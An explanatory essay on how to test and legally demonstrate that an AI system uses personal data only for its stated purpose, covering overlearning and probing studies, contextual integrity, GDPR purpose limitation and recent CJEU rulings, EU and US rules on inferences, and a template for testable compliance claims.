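# Verifying that an AI system uses its inputs only for its stated purpose

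## Why limiting the data does not limit what a model infers

An AI system that receives personal data for one task can often infer more from it than the task requires. A hospital's image classifier can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and a shop's software can infer that a customer is pregnant from what she buys. Privacy law has two rules meant to keep data tied to its task. *Purpose limitation* forbids using data collected for a stated purpose in ways incompatible with that purpose. *Data minimisation* allows a system to take in only the data its purpose requires. Both rules appear in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and many other countries have versions of them.

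The two rules were developed for data that someone hands over, such as a form, a blood test or a purchase record. The OECD's privacy guidelines call the second one "collection limitation". A form is fairly easy to check, because an auditor can list the fields, ask what each one is for and strike out any that aren't needed. But that list doesn't include the conclusions a program draws from the remaining fields. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) defends both rules and argues that many systems could run on much less data than they take. It also concedes that rich records about a whole population often make it possible to infer unrecorded facts about individuals, which makes the consequences of processing hard to judge in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026)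 counts seven states that information goes through in an AI system, including collected, inferred, remembered and acted upon. According to the paper, classical data governance covers only the first.

A *protected attribute* is a fact about a person that the system must not use for the task, such as health, race or pregnancy. An *out-of-purpose inference* is a conclusion about a person that the stated purpose does not require.

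### Five stages

A system can acquire information, infer more from it, use it, disclose it and retain it. Any one of these five stages can go wrong even when the other four work properly.

A clinic might use an assistant to summarise patient notes. The assistant runs on a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A patient is having her hearing aid refitted, and the assistant's stated purpose is to tell the audiologist what he needs to know for that appointment. It opens her hearing tests and her list of medicines. The medicines are relevant because some drugs damage hearing, so the assistant complies with data minimisation at the acquiring stage.

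The medication list shows folic acid and a tablet for nausea, both started last month, so she is probably pregnant. No field in the record contains this, and the refitting does not depend on it. The assistant read nothing it should not have, so if the model concludes that she is pregnant, the failure is at the inference stage.

The inferred pregnancy may affect what the assistant produces even if the summary doesn't mention it. Suppose the assistant also proposes a follow-up date and, because of the inference, chooses one well after the birth. The inference has then changed an output (using), and no reader of the summary could tell why. Or suppose the date would have been the same anyway, but the summary contains the line "likely early pregnancy" and the front desk gets a copy (disclosing). The assistant can also disclose the pregnancy without stating it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a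 way to control what AI agents reveal. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as email or file search, that takes a series of steps on its own. One failure the paper covers is an agent that omits the sensitive fact but gives the recipient enough context to deduce it. For example, a receptionist could deduce the pregnancy from a summary that lists folic acid and nausea tablets.

Retention is the easiest stage to miss. The assistant writes a faultless summary today but saves "probably pregnant" to its memory. Three months later, someone asks it to write to the patient's employer about a telephone that works with her hearing aid, and the draft mentions maternity leave. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), on the persistent memory of AI systems, describes a similar case in which medical details that a user shared for health advice resurface in an email to a colleague.

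An assistant with access to the whole hospital archive also breaches data minimisation, even if it never infers anything outside its task. *SkillPrivus* (2026), an audit of add-on "skills" for agents, flags permissions that exceed the task's needs, even when a skill leaves them unused. It separately flags any skill that infers a new sensitive attribute outside its claimed task. Under that scheme, whether an inference is a violation depends on its purpose. If the same patient had come in for a prescription, her pregnancy would have been among the first things the doctor needed to know.

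### Overlearning

A model can infer things its task doesn't require without anyone designing it to. A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, which compute long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. Training adjusts the network until those numbers serve the task, but ordinary training doesn't penalize numbers that are also useful for other tasks. For example, the edges and shapes that help to tell a man's face from a woman's also help to tell one man from another. The effect is probably broader with text, because wording reveals so much about the writer. According to *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), Staab and colleagues showed that language models infer personal attributes from users' posts.

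Researchers find out what a hidden state contains by training a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict an attribute from hidden states. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, used probes on models trained for seven simple tasks. Two of these models classified images by gender, one using about 23,000 small face images and the other using 74,000 photographs of 500 people. Race and identity were almost uncorrelated with gender in these collections, so nobody could have inferred them from the models' answers. The probes used only the last hidden layer, where one would expect to find the least irrelevant information.

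Song and Shmatikov then tried to *censor* the attribute in two ways. Adversarial training trains the network on its task alongside a second model that predicts the attribute from the hidden state, and penalizes the network when the prediction is correct. The information-theoretic method limits how much information the hidden state can carry about the attribute and about the input as a whole. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

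| Task, and attribute probed | Attribute: guessing | Attribute: no censoring | Attribute: adversarial | Attribute: information-theoretic | Task, for the same three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face; race | 42.52 | 62.18 | 53.28 | 53.30 | 90.38 / 90.15 / 88.15 |
| Gender of a face; identity | 1.42 | 33.65 | 30.23 | 10.61 | 98.77 / 97.90 / 97.66 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene; type of scene | 1.37 | 31.03 | 12.56 | 2.29 | 91.41 / 90.84 / 89.82 |
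| Age of a tweet's author; which author | 6.93 | 38.46 | 34.27 | none given | 76.22 / 57.97 / none given |

For the tweets, censoring severely reduced accuracy on the task and barely reduced the leak. For the scenes, the information-theoretic method removed nearly all of the leak and lowered task accuracy by less than two points. Song and Shmatikov wrote that censoring cannot prevent overlearning, but their figures support only the weaker claim that it does not reliably prevent it. They also found two other reasons to distrust censoring. After adversarial training, a second network trained to convert censored hidden states back into uncensored ones raised the accuracy of inferring race from 53.28% to 59.38%. And when they trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race, a probe could still infer race from it on a mixed set of faces, with an accuracy between 60.81% and 61.99%. Censoring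 could not have been used in that case, because it needs examples that differ in the attribute and the training data contained only one race.

Comparing the probe with guessing is a weak test, because a probe trained on the raw pixels might do just as well. In that case, 62.18% would only mean that the network had not discarded the information. In a different experiment, Song and Shmatikov retrained the networks on a small sample to predict the sensitive attribute, and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same sample. With a sample 2% the size of the original data, the retrained networks scored 4.72 points higher for race and 12.99 points higher for the author of a tweet. Six of the seven datasets showed a gain at every sample size, while the gain for medical records stayed around zero. So training for the first task usually did produce something useful for the second.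 None of this shows that the gender classifier *used* race to decide on gender, which is a separate question and harder to test.

These networks were small by today's standards, but later work mostly agrees with the study. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls the 2019 evidence too narrow to support a claim about machine learning in general, and supplies a proof. It measures leakage as an attacker's success rate at guessing an attribute from the hidden state and the task's answer together, divided by the success rate from the answer alone. The paper proves that if the hidden state improves guesses about the task by some factor, it improves the attacker's guesses about some attribute by at least that factor. For example, features that raise accuracy on the task from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, must leak something else by a factor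 of 1.8 or more.

The proof assumes that for any input, every answer has some chance of being the right one. This is plausible for labels such as "smiling" but false when the input determines the answer exactly, in which case a leak-free hidden state is possible. The proof also doesn't show which attribute leaks, and it could be one that nobody minds leaking. But in experiments with twelve attributes of face photographs, Stadler and colleagues found a leak larger than the task's own gain for every task they tried. When they censored the attribute that leaked most, another leaked in its place.

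Some leakage comes from the answer itself, however clean the hidden state. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical case with 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the protected attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Guesses about such an attribute are usually scored by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier scores a random case with the attribute higher than a random case without it, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. By the paper's formula, someone who knows only the diagnosis reaches an AUC of about 0.89 on the tube. No limit on the model's input or hidden state can lower that as long as the diagnosis is correct and the recipient sees it. The hidden states also held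 information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals, since He and colleagues could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis after applying a standard method of removing the attribute.

There are limits to what a model can infer from a given set of data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that many spectacular results rest on poor proxies for what the model is supposed to infer. One well-known study claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of people's social media pictures, but its only evidence of who was depressed was a questionnaire filled in by online workers. High accuracy at predicting such a label is weak evidence that a model can detect the illness. This objection applies more to ambitious claims than to simpler inferences, such as identifying race from a face or a tube in an X-ray. A wrong guess about a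 patient also does not protect her if the system acts on it.

### Contextual integrity

If minimising the data is not enough, one might try to regulate where information goes. The most developed theory of this kind is *contextual integrity*, which Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, first published in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the conditions of sharing, such as consent or confidence. When a patient gives her doctor a list of her medicines in confidence, the flow is appropriate. If the recipient were her employer and nothing else changed, the flow would be a violation.

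However, the transfer of the list of medicines can meet the norm on all five parameters without settling whether the recipient may infer the pregnancy. The norm covers the transfer of the list from one party to another. The recipient makes the inference afterwards, without another party sending anything.

Nissenbaum describes a "food chain" in which analysts derive higher-order data (pregnancy) from lower-order data (purchases of vitamins and toiletries). Her best-known example is the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. She argues that the conclusion needs its own assessment, just as the harmlessness of fertiliser and diesel fuel does not make a fertiliser bomb acceptable. She rejects, as general rules, both companies' usual assumption that they may do with the conclusion whatever they may do with the purchases, and many people's instinct that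 the norms for pregnancy should also apply to the vitamins. If the norm is that a shop learns of a pregnancy only when the customer tells it, then learning of it through statistics breaks the norm.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) goes further, arguing that contextual integrity cannot explain privacy violations in systems that predict or infer things from user data. That seems too strong, given what Nissenbaum says about Target. But her answer works only once somebody knows what the system has inferred. She names raw signals, such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, as the hardest case for the theory, because people have no norms about data whose meaning they cannot see. A hidden state is surely a similar case, since it consists of several hundred unlabelled numbers, one combination of which may represent "pregnant".

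The five parameters also omit what the recipient does with the information, and *Beyond Disclosure* notes that the legal concept of purpose does not correspond neatly to them. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". As an example of existing rules that already cover use, Engelmann and Nissenbaum cite the privacy rules under HIPAA, the American health-records law, which specify who may receive health information and what the recipients may do with it.

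Song and Shmatikov reached a similar conclusion on technical grounds. They reasoned that if nobody can list what a model has learned, regulators should focus on how people use it. For the clinic, that would mean a rule against acting on, sharing or storing the inference that a patient is pregnant, and perhaps against making it at all. An auditor can inspect a list of medicines, but would need other evidence to check compliance with such a rule. The remaining questions are whether the clinic can limit the inference itself and whether anyone can check that the limit holds.

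## What the law requires to be shown

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires personal data to be collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and any further processing to be compatible with them. The duty falls on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The clinic is the controller for the hearing-aid patient's data. The company that runs the model on the clinic's behalf is usually a *processor*, which acts on the clinic's instructions.

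Article 5(2) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the clinic cannot wait for a patient to prove that the assistant misused information about her pregnancy. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on a claim against a Bulgarian tax agency that had lost data to hackers. It held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate. Article 5(2) does not specify how strong the proof must be or what kind of test would provide it.

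### Purposes and compatibility

The fullest account of the rule is *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of national privacy regulators since replaced by the European Data Protection Board. The Working Party wrote it under the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the GDPR includes most of the opinion's test.

According to the opinion, a purpose must be detailed enough to show which processing it covers. "Marketing purposes" or "improving users' experience" will usually be too vague. If the clinic records the assistant's purpose as "patient care", almost any medical conclusion falls within it, including the pregnancy. The pregnancy would fall outside a narrower purpose, such as "telling the audiologist what he needs to know to refit a hearing aid". Showing that a system complies with a broad purpose is easy but proves very little, so a regulator should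 read the purpose before the test results.

The Working Party counted every operation after collection as further processing, even when the purpose stays the same. An inference from a list of medicines must therefore be compatible with the purpose for which the clinic obtained the list. When the purpose has changed, and neither consent nor a specific law covers the new one, Article 6(4) tells the controller to consider:

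- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- any safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose the assistant proposes a later follow-up date because it has inferred the pregnancy. The purposes are somewhat linked, since the follow-up belongs to the same course of treatment. But a patient who discloses her medicines for an ear appointment probably doesn't expect them to delay the next one. The data concern her health, and the delay may leave her with a badly fitted hearing aid for months. There is also little safeguard, because neither she nor the audiologist knows why the date moved. A regulator would probably find this use incompatible with the original purpose.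 The clinic could reply that it is considerate not to book appointments around a birth. Article 6(4) doesn't assign the factors weights that would settle the argument, which the clinic could have avoided by asking her.

According to the Working Party's opinion, an organisation that wants to predict the behaviour or preferences of particular customers will almost always need their opt-in consent. An organisation that only looks for general trends may be able to rely on safeguards that keep the analysis separate from decisions about individuals. In one of the opinion's examples, a shop predicts pregnancies from purchases, which the Working Party considered incompatible with the purpose of the original sales.

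### Data that could reveal a sensitive trait

A stricter rule applies to *special categories* of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9(1) forbids processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of healthcare. The CJEU has twice held that ordinary data can fall under this rule because of what someone could infer from them.

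The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT*, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. Heads of publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can often deduce sexual orientation from it. It was unclear whether Article 9 of the GDPR covers such data, because the article refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, which suggests a closer connection. The CJEU acknowledged the difference but declined to rely on it, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses "reveal". It held that publishing data liable to disclose sexual orientation indirectly is processing of special categories of personal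 data. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a legal commentary, called this a very broad interpretation and predicted a significant impact on organisations that process personal data.

In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the CJEU applied the same reasoning to shopping. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist needed customers' explicit consent to handle their orders, which contained names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines. The CJEU held that these were health data, because data need only be "capable of revealing" a person's state of health through deduction. The German court had pointed out that a customer might be buying for somebody else. The CJEU replied that a certain degree of probability is enough, and that the other person might also be identifiable, for example from the delivery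 address.

The court added that the prohibition applies even if the conclusion is wrong or the controller does not want to draw it. The judgment also allows national law to let competitors sue over breaches of the GDPR, so competitors as well as regulators can demand evidence.

The advocate general who advised the court had thought the connection between such an order and the customer's health too uncertain. His concern has some force, because the judgment sets no minimum probability for the deduction. A surname can suggest ethnic origin and a weekly grocery order can suggest religion, so Article 9 could cover most records about people.

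The rule on sensitive data therefore depends on what the data could reveal, while purpose limitation depends on what the controller does with them. A pharmacy could prove that its software has never inferred an illness from an order and still be processing health data, for which it needs consent or another exception. A clinic with a valid exception for processing a list of medicines could still breach purpose limitation by using the list to guess whether a patient is pregnant.

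If a shop's model can identify pregnant customers from their purchases, that is evidence that the purchases are sensitive data under Article 9, even if the shop ran the test to reassure a regulator. If the model cannot identify them, the purchases may still be sensitive, because another method might succeed. A test showing that the shop's offers stay the same whether or not a customer is pregnant is evidence that the shop complies with purpose limitation, but it does not affect whether Article 9 applies.

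### Whether an encoded attribute is "processed"

Suppose the patient's pregnancy never affects the assistant's output, but a probe could read it from a hidden state. The CJEU has not decided whether the clinic would then have processed the fact that she is pregnant.

There is a good textual argument that a controller processes an inference encoded in its model's hidden state, even if the model never outputs it. Article 4(2) defines processing as any operation on personal data, automated or not, which includes computing a hidden state from a patient's record. While the program runs, the resulting numbers relate to a known patient. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examination script, the CJEU held that personal data include opinions and assessments as well as facts, so an inference can qualify. Training a probe looks like an automated form of the "deduction" in *Lindenapotheke*. Under that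 judgment, it doesn't matter that nobody wanted the result or that it is often wrong, so even a probe as inaccurate as Song and Shmatikov's for race might be enough. There is also a practical argument that if only outputs counted, a controller could let an inference influence its decisions and deny having processed it.

The main objection is that this argument would apply too widely. The list of medicines already reveals the pregnancy, so a spreadsheet that holds the list would be "processing" the pregnancy in the same sense. A court might also distinguish a deduction that any reader of an order can make from one that requires access to a model's internal numbers, a set of labelled examples and a trained probe. On the separate question of whether a person is identifiable, recital 26 of the GDPR covers only the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a court applied that standard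 here, numbers that exist for a fraction of a second on a vendor's server might not count as revealing anything. The facts of the two judgments also differ from this situation, since one concerned publication on the internet and the other concerned orders that a pharmacist could read.

The wording of Article 9 seems to support "processed" more strongly, but adopting that reading would often change little. A hidden state computed from a patient's record cannot contain more information about her pregnancy than the record and the model together supply. If the record was already sensitive, Article 9 applied before the model ran. The reading matters more when people cannot see the attribute in the input. Radiologists, for example, do not normally read a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Under a literal reading of *Lindenapotheke*, X-rays became data revealing race once somebody built a network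 that could detect it, even in hospitals that have never used such a network.

Purpose limitation is more useful here. An encoded attribute that changes no output, reaches no recipient and disappears when the program ends has almost no consequences for the patient, so it is hard to call it an incompatible use. But the clinic would need evidence that the attribute has no effect. The legal dispute then depends on whether the model *uses* the attribute, meaning that some step in the program is both a proxy for the attribute and an influence on the output.

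### Rules that name the inference

Some laws prohibit or regulate particular inferences directly. The EU's AI Act has two such bans, both in force since February 2025. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Neither ban involves a compatibility test, so outside those exceptions an employer that uses AI to monitor the moods of staff breaks the law even if it has recorded a precise and well-argued purpose for doing so.

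The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices (2025) interpret the emotion ban fairly narrowly. They limit it to emotions inferred from biometric data, so it covers software that judges an employee's mood from typing rhythm but not from the wording of emails. They class pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. The ban stops a call centre from using voice analysis to track anger in its employees but not in its customers. Article 5(1)(g) does not list health, so neither provision would prevent the clinic's assistant from inferring a pregnancy from a list of medicines.

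The bans are also poorly suited to overlearning. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system by its purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions, and Article 5(1)(g) applies only to systems that categorise individuals. A face classifier trained to estimate age may encode race in its hidden states without categorising anyone by race. A company that used a probe on those states to sort its customers by race would probably fall within the ban. The relevant evidence for an auditor is what the provider designed and marketed the system to do, and what the system outputs. Hidden states would matter mainly if a later step uses them.

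Several American states also cover inferred data, but they differ on what triggers the rule. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see such inferences even when the business generated them internally. But the act's right to limit the use of sensitive information does not cover information processed "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". That exception depends on the business's purpose, whereas in *Lindenapotheke* the controller's aim was irrelevant.

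Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, and its definition of "collect" includes "infer" and "derive". The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer's pregnancy prediction score, which is protected, while a record of ordinary toiletry purchases usually is not. A Washington shop therefore has a defence if it can show that it never computes such a score. The same evidence would not help a European shop under *Lindenapotheke* if its sales records already reveal a customer's pregnancy.

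Colorado's privacy rules generally require a business to get consent to process sensitive inferences about an adult. They make an exception if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the business deletes the inference within 24 hours, does not share it, and does not use it for anything else. An auditor can check most of those conditions from logs and deletion records, so they are easier to verify than a general duty to keep uses compatible with the stated purpose.

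### Two proposals

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that European law protects people better against the collection of data than against conclusions drawn from them. It proposes a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a data controller would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference that seems unreasonable.

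For the clinic, relevance would matter most, because a pregnancy may be easy to infer accurately and still have nothing to do with a hearing aid. Companies would object that the explanations are expensive and expose trade secrets. A more awkward objection is that, to show its inferences are reliable, a controller needs correct answers to compare them with, so it might have to collect the information it was supposed to leave alone. The proposal also assumes that the controller knows which inferences it draws. It would therefore suit a bank that calculates a risk score better than a clinic whose model unintentionally encodes a pregnancy, unless controllers also had a duty to look for unintended inferences.

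In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier point out that a trained model may contain no personal data in the legal sense, so the GDPR may not restrict its reuse. For example, researchers could, with patients' consent, train a model to recognise psychiatric illness, and an insurer or employer could later apply it to people who never took part. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose applying purpose limitation to the model itself. Whoever trains a model would have to specify its purpose, and the restriction would still apply when others receive or reuse the model.

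This would close a gap in the compatibility test, which applies to the data and not the model. However, companies sell general-purpose models for almost any task. A regulator could reject "any lawful task" as a purpose, which would make such models very hard to offer, or accept it, which would leave the rule with little content. A restriction on models would also not solve the problem in the clinic, because a model licensed only for audiology summaries could still infer the pregnancy while writing one. Because the proposal limits only which tasks people use a model for, evidence about what the model infers or uses during a permitted task would still be necessary.

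### The Digital Omnibus and the Irish commitments

The EU may soon amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have limited the rule on sensitive data to data that reveal a trait directly, undoing *OT*, but the Commission left this out of its formal proposal. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* highlights two of the remaining changes. One would confirm "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for developing and operating AI systems, and the other would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets.

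The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the states kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The position is not law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in the Parliament still disagreed widely in early October.

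The provision on legitimate interests is now Article 88bis. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, argues that the article would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, and that the safeguards it mentions already apply to all processing. The claim about safeguards seems right, but the claim about automatic lawfulness is probably too strong. *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report by KIberblick on the agreed text, notes that controllers would still have to balance their interests against those of the people concerned. A legal basis and a compatible purpose are also separate requirements, so a clinic with a legitimate interest in running its assistant would still have to keep the assistant to its task.

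An earlier version of the text, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, would change purpose limitation more directly. It would treat further processing for scientific research, including research by private companies, as compatible with the original purpose regardless of the Article 6(4) factors, as long as suitable safeguards apply. The GDPR already favours research, but this wording would make clear that a controller can skip the compatibility test for research. The June draft would also extend the duty to build data protection into a system's design from controllers to processors, which would include many companies that run models for others.

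The exception for sensitive data is narrower than its critics' slogans suggest. KIberblick explains that such data may be present in training data only incidentally and as a residue, and that a company must delete any it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) in the Council of the EU's June draft adds that the controller should protect such data from being "used to infer outputs" as well as from disclosure, and should have processes to "monitor and demonstrate the effectiveness" of its measures. The protection against inference would cover a sensitive fact that changes an appointment date without appearing in the text, which a filter that only searches outputs for sensitive words would miss.

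Under the same recital, the exception should not cover sensitive data that a system acquires or receives while in use, so it would not cover the list of medicines that the clinic's assistant opens. Purchases that reveal a pregnancy are already health data under *Lindenapotheke*, so a shop that gave its system such purchase records would have supplied sensitive data, though it might argue that the records are not sensitive and that the model only inferred the pregnancy. On the June wording, the Omnibus would therefore ease the rules on training and leave those on inference during use much as they are.

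The latest action by a regulator also focuses on training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) on 4 December. The statement concerns agents that users connect to their email and private messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data that their agents and similar tools extracted from these services. The regulator told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also committed not to train on special categories of data, though discussions on this continue.

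The Data Protection Commission noted that people who write to the user of an agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. The commitments on training protect them from only one use of those messages, and do not stop an agent from reading a friend's email, inferring that she is pregnant and acting on the inference for its user. The Commission expressly limited its statement to training and says it will continue to assess other issues with agents. Checking the commitments would mainly require records of where training data came from, whereas checking what an agent infers during use requires tests of the running system.

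### Evidence a regulator could request

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a regulator order a controller to provide information, carry out audits, and obtain access to equipment and personal data. For high-risk processing, the controller should already have written an impact assessment under Article 35. A regulator investigating the clinic could start with the written purpose and ask for evidence at each stage:

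| Stage | Main legal question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Did the assistant open only what the appointment required? | Its permissions, the reason for each, and access logs for a sample of appointments |
| Inferring | Could the data reveal a sensitive trait, and which exception applies? | A list of such traits, tests of what the model can infer, and the exception claimed for each |
| Using | Did an inference affect an output for an incompatible purpose? | Tests of whether dates and summaries change with signs of pregnancy, and a written compatibility assessment for any intended effect |
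| Disclosing | Did a recipient learn more than the purpose allowed? | The recipients of each summary, and a sample checked for both direct statements and revealing details |
| Retaining | Did the assistant keep an inference it no longer needed? | The contents of its memory, deletion rules, and proof that deletion works |

The clinic may not be able to supply all of this alone. Article 28 requires a processor to give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and to allow audits. That helps with logs and stored memories, but whether it entitles the clinic to a model's hidden states is less clear, especially if the vendor rents the model from another company. A regulator could ask the vendor directly, but the clinic would be wiser to put access for testing into the contract.

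Testing can also create a legal problem. To find out whether the assistant infers pregnancy, a tester usually needs records of patients whose pregnancies are known, which are health data collected for their care. The Council of the EU's June draft cites the AI Act as a legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect and correct bias. But testing whether a system stays within its purpose may not count as bias detection, particularly if the system treats everyone equally well and infers too much. Some tests can use invented patient records instead. For the others, the clinic would need an exception under Article 9 before testing.

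## Wording a claim that can be tested

A clinic that says its assistant "uses patient data only for its purpose" could mean any of four things about the hearing-aid patient:

- The assistant cannot infer that she is pregnant.
- The assistant could infer it but does not.
- The assistant may infer it, but the inference changes nothing that it produces.
- The assistant does not disclose the pregnancy to anyone.

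The first claim is the strongest and the hardest to support. A single method that extracts the pregnancy from the model disproves it, but failed attempts don't prove it, because a better method might still succeed. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues do not try to establish it in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), because nobody can guarantee that a company with detailed background knowledge is unable to infer a given fact about a customer. They ask instead that a system "simulate ignorance" of the protected attribute, which means that it never makes the inference or that the inference has no effect on its decisions.

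The second claim depends on what "infers" means. A probe might be able to read the pregnancy from a hidden state even though no later step in the model does. A tester has to say whether "infers" means that the information can be read from the hidden state or that the model itself extracts it. The third claim avoids this problem because it concerns only cause and effect. It is also the closest of the four to purpose limitation.

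Each of the first three claims implies the next, but the claim about disclosure is separate. An assistant can disclose a pregnancy without having inferred it, by listing the tablets that point to it. It can also use the fact that someone is pregnant without disclosing it, by moving an appointment.

### A template

A claim that someone can test needs at least five details, which fit into one sentence:

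> When the system performs *this task* for *this population*, it does not infer, use or disclose *this attribute* beyond *this threshold*, assuming *this much honesty from the vendor*.

The clinic might write, "When the assistant proposes follow-up dates for women aged 18 to 45 who are having a hearing aid refitted here, an inferred pregnancy changes the date for at most 1 in 100 of those who are pregnant. This assumes that the vendor gave us the same version to test as it runs for patients."

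The claim has to name a specific attribute. "Health" includes thousands of conditions, some of which the audiologist needs to know about, so no test could cover it. The claim also has to name the task, because the same inference may be necessary for a prescription and irrelevant to a hearing aid.

It is easy to choose the wrong population for a test. Most hearing-aid patients are old, so in a test on all of them, a model could separate pregnant patients from the rest fairly well by age and sex alone. The test would reveal little about whether the model uses the list of medicines. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which two facts about people are unrelated across the world, closely related in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and closely related in Atlanta. A hiring program sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta would pass or fail depending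 on which population the auditor chose.

The claim needs a threshold because no sample can show that something never happens. If a tester tries 300 cases and the date never changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The methods an auditor can rely on depend on what the auditor assumes about the vendor. Datta and colleagues assume that whoever runs the system supplies accurate information and does not try to evade detection. That assumption is reasonable for a company checking its own software, but a regulator investigating a complaint may not want to make it.

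### Purpose as a plan

The template does not specify how to tell whether an action serves the task. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, noticed that earlier software for enforcing purpose rules relied on someone's intuition to label each action with its purpose. They proposed defining an action as being for a purpose if the person or program chose it as part of a plan to serve that purpose as well as possible. The result does not matter, so a doctor who orders a test that fails has still ordered it for treatment.

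They describe such plans with a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in steps under uncertainty. It has a set of states and a set of actions. For each action in each state, it gives the probability of every possible next state and a reward, which here measures how well the action serves the purpose. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. A strategy assigns an action to every state, and the value of following strategy σ from state q is

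V(q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ P(q′ | q, σ(q)) · V(q′)

where r is the reward and the sum runs over the possible next states q′. A strategy that makes this value as high as possible from every state is a best plan for the purpose.

Their main example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. He takes an X-ray and sends the patient's record to his practice. The hospital allows such referrals only for treatment, and an auditor suspects he made this one for the fee. In the auditor's model, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis with probability 0.9. Otherwise the doctor needs the practice's test, which succeeds with probability 0.8. A diagnosis earns a reward of 12.

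Suppose the log shows that the X-ray was clear and the doctor sent the record anyway before making his diagnosis. The referral delayed the diagnosis by one step, so the value of the diagnosis fell from 12γ to 12γ², or from 10.8 to 9.72 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. No optimal plan for treatment includes this referral, so the doctor broke the rule.

This test would miss a pointless referral made after the diagnosis, because there is no reward left to delay. Tschantz and colleagues therefore also exclude plans with redundant actions, which the doctor could leave out without losing anything. They do not require an action to be necessary, because that would be too strict. A doctor who must consult one of two equally good specialists does not need either one in particular, but whichever he chooses, the referral is for treatment.

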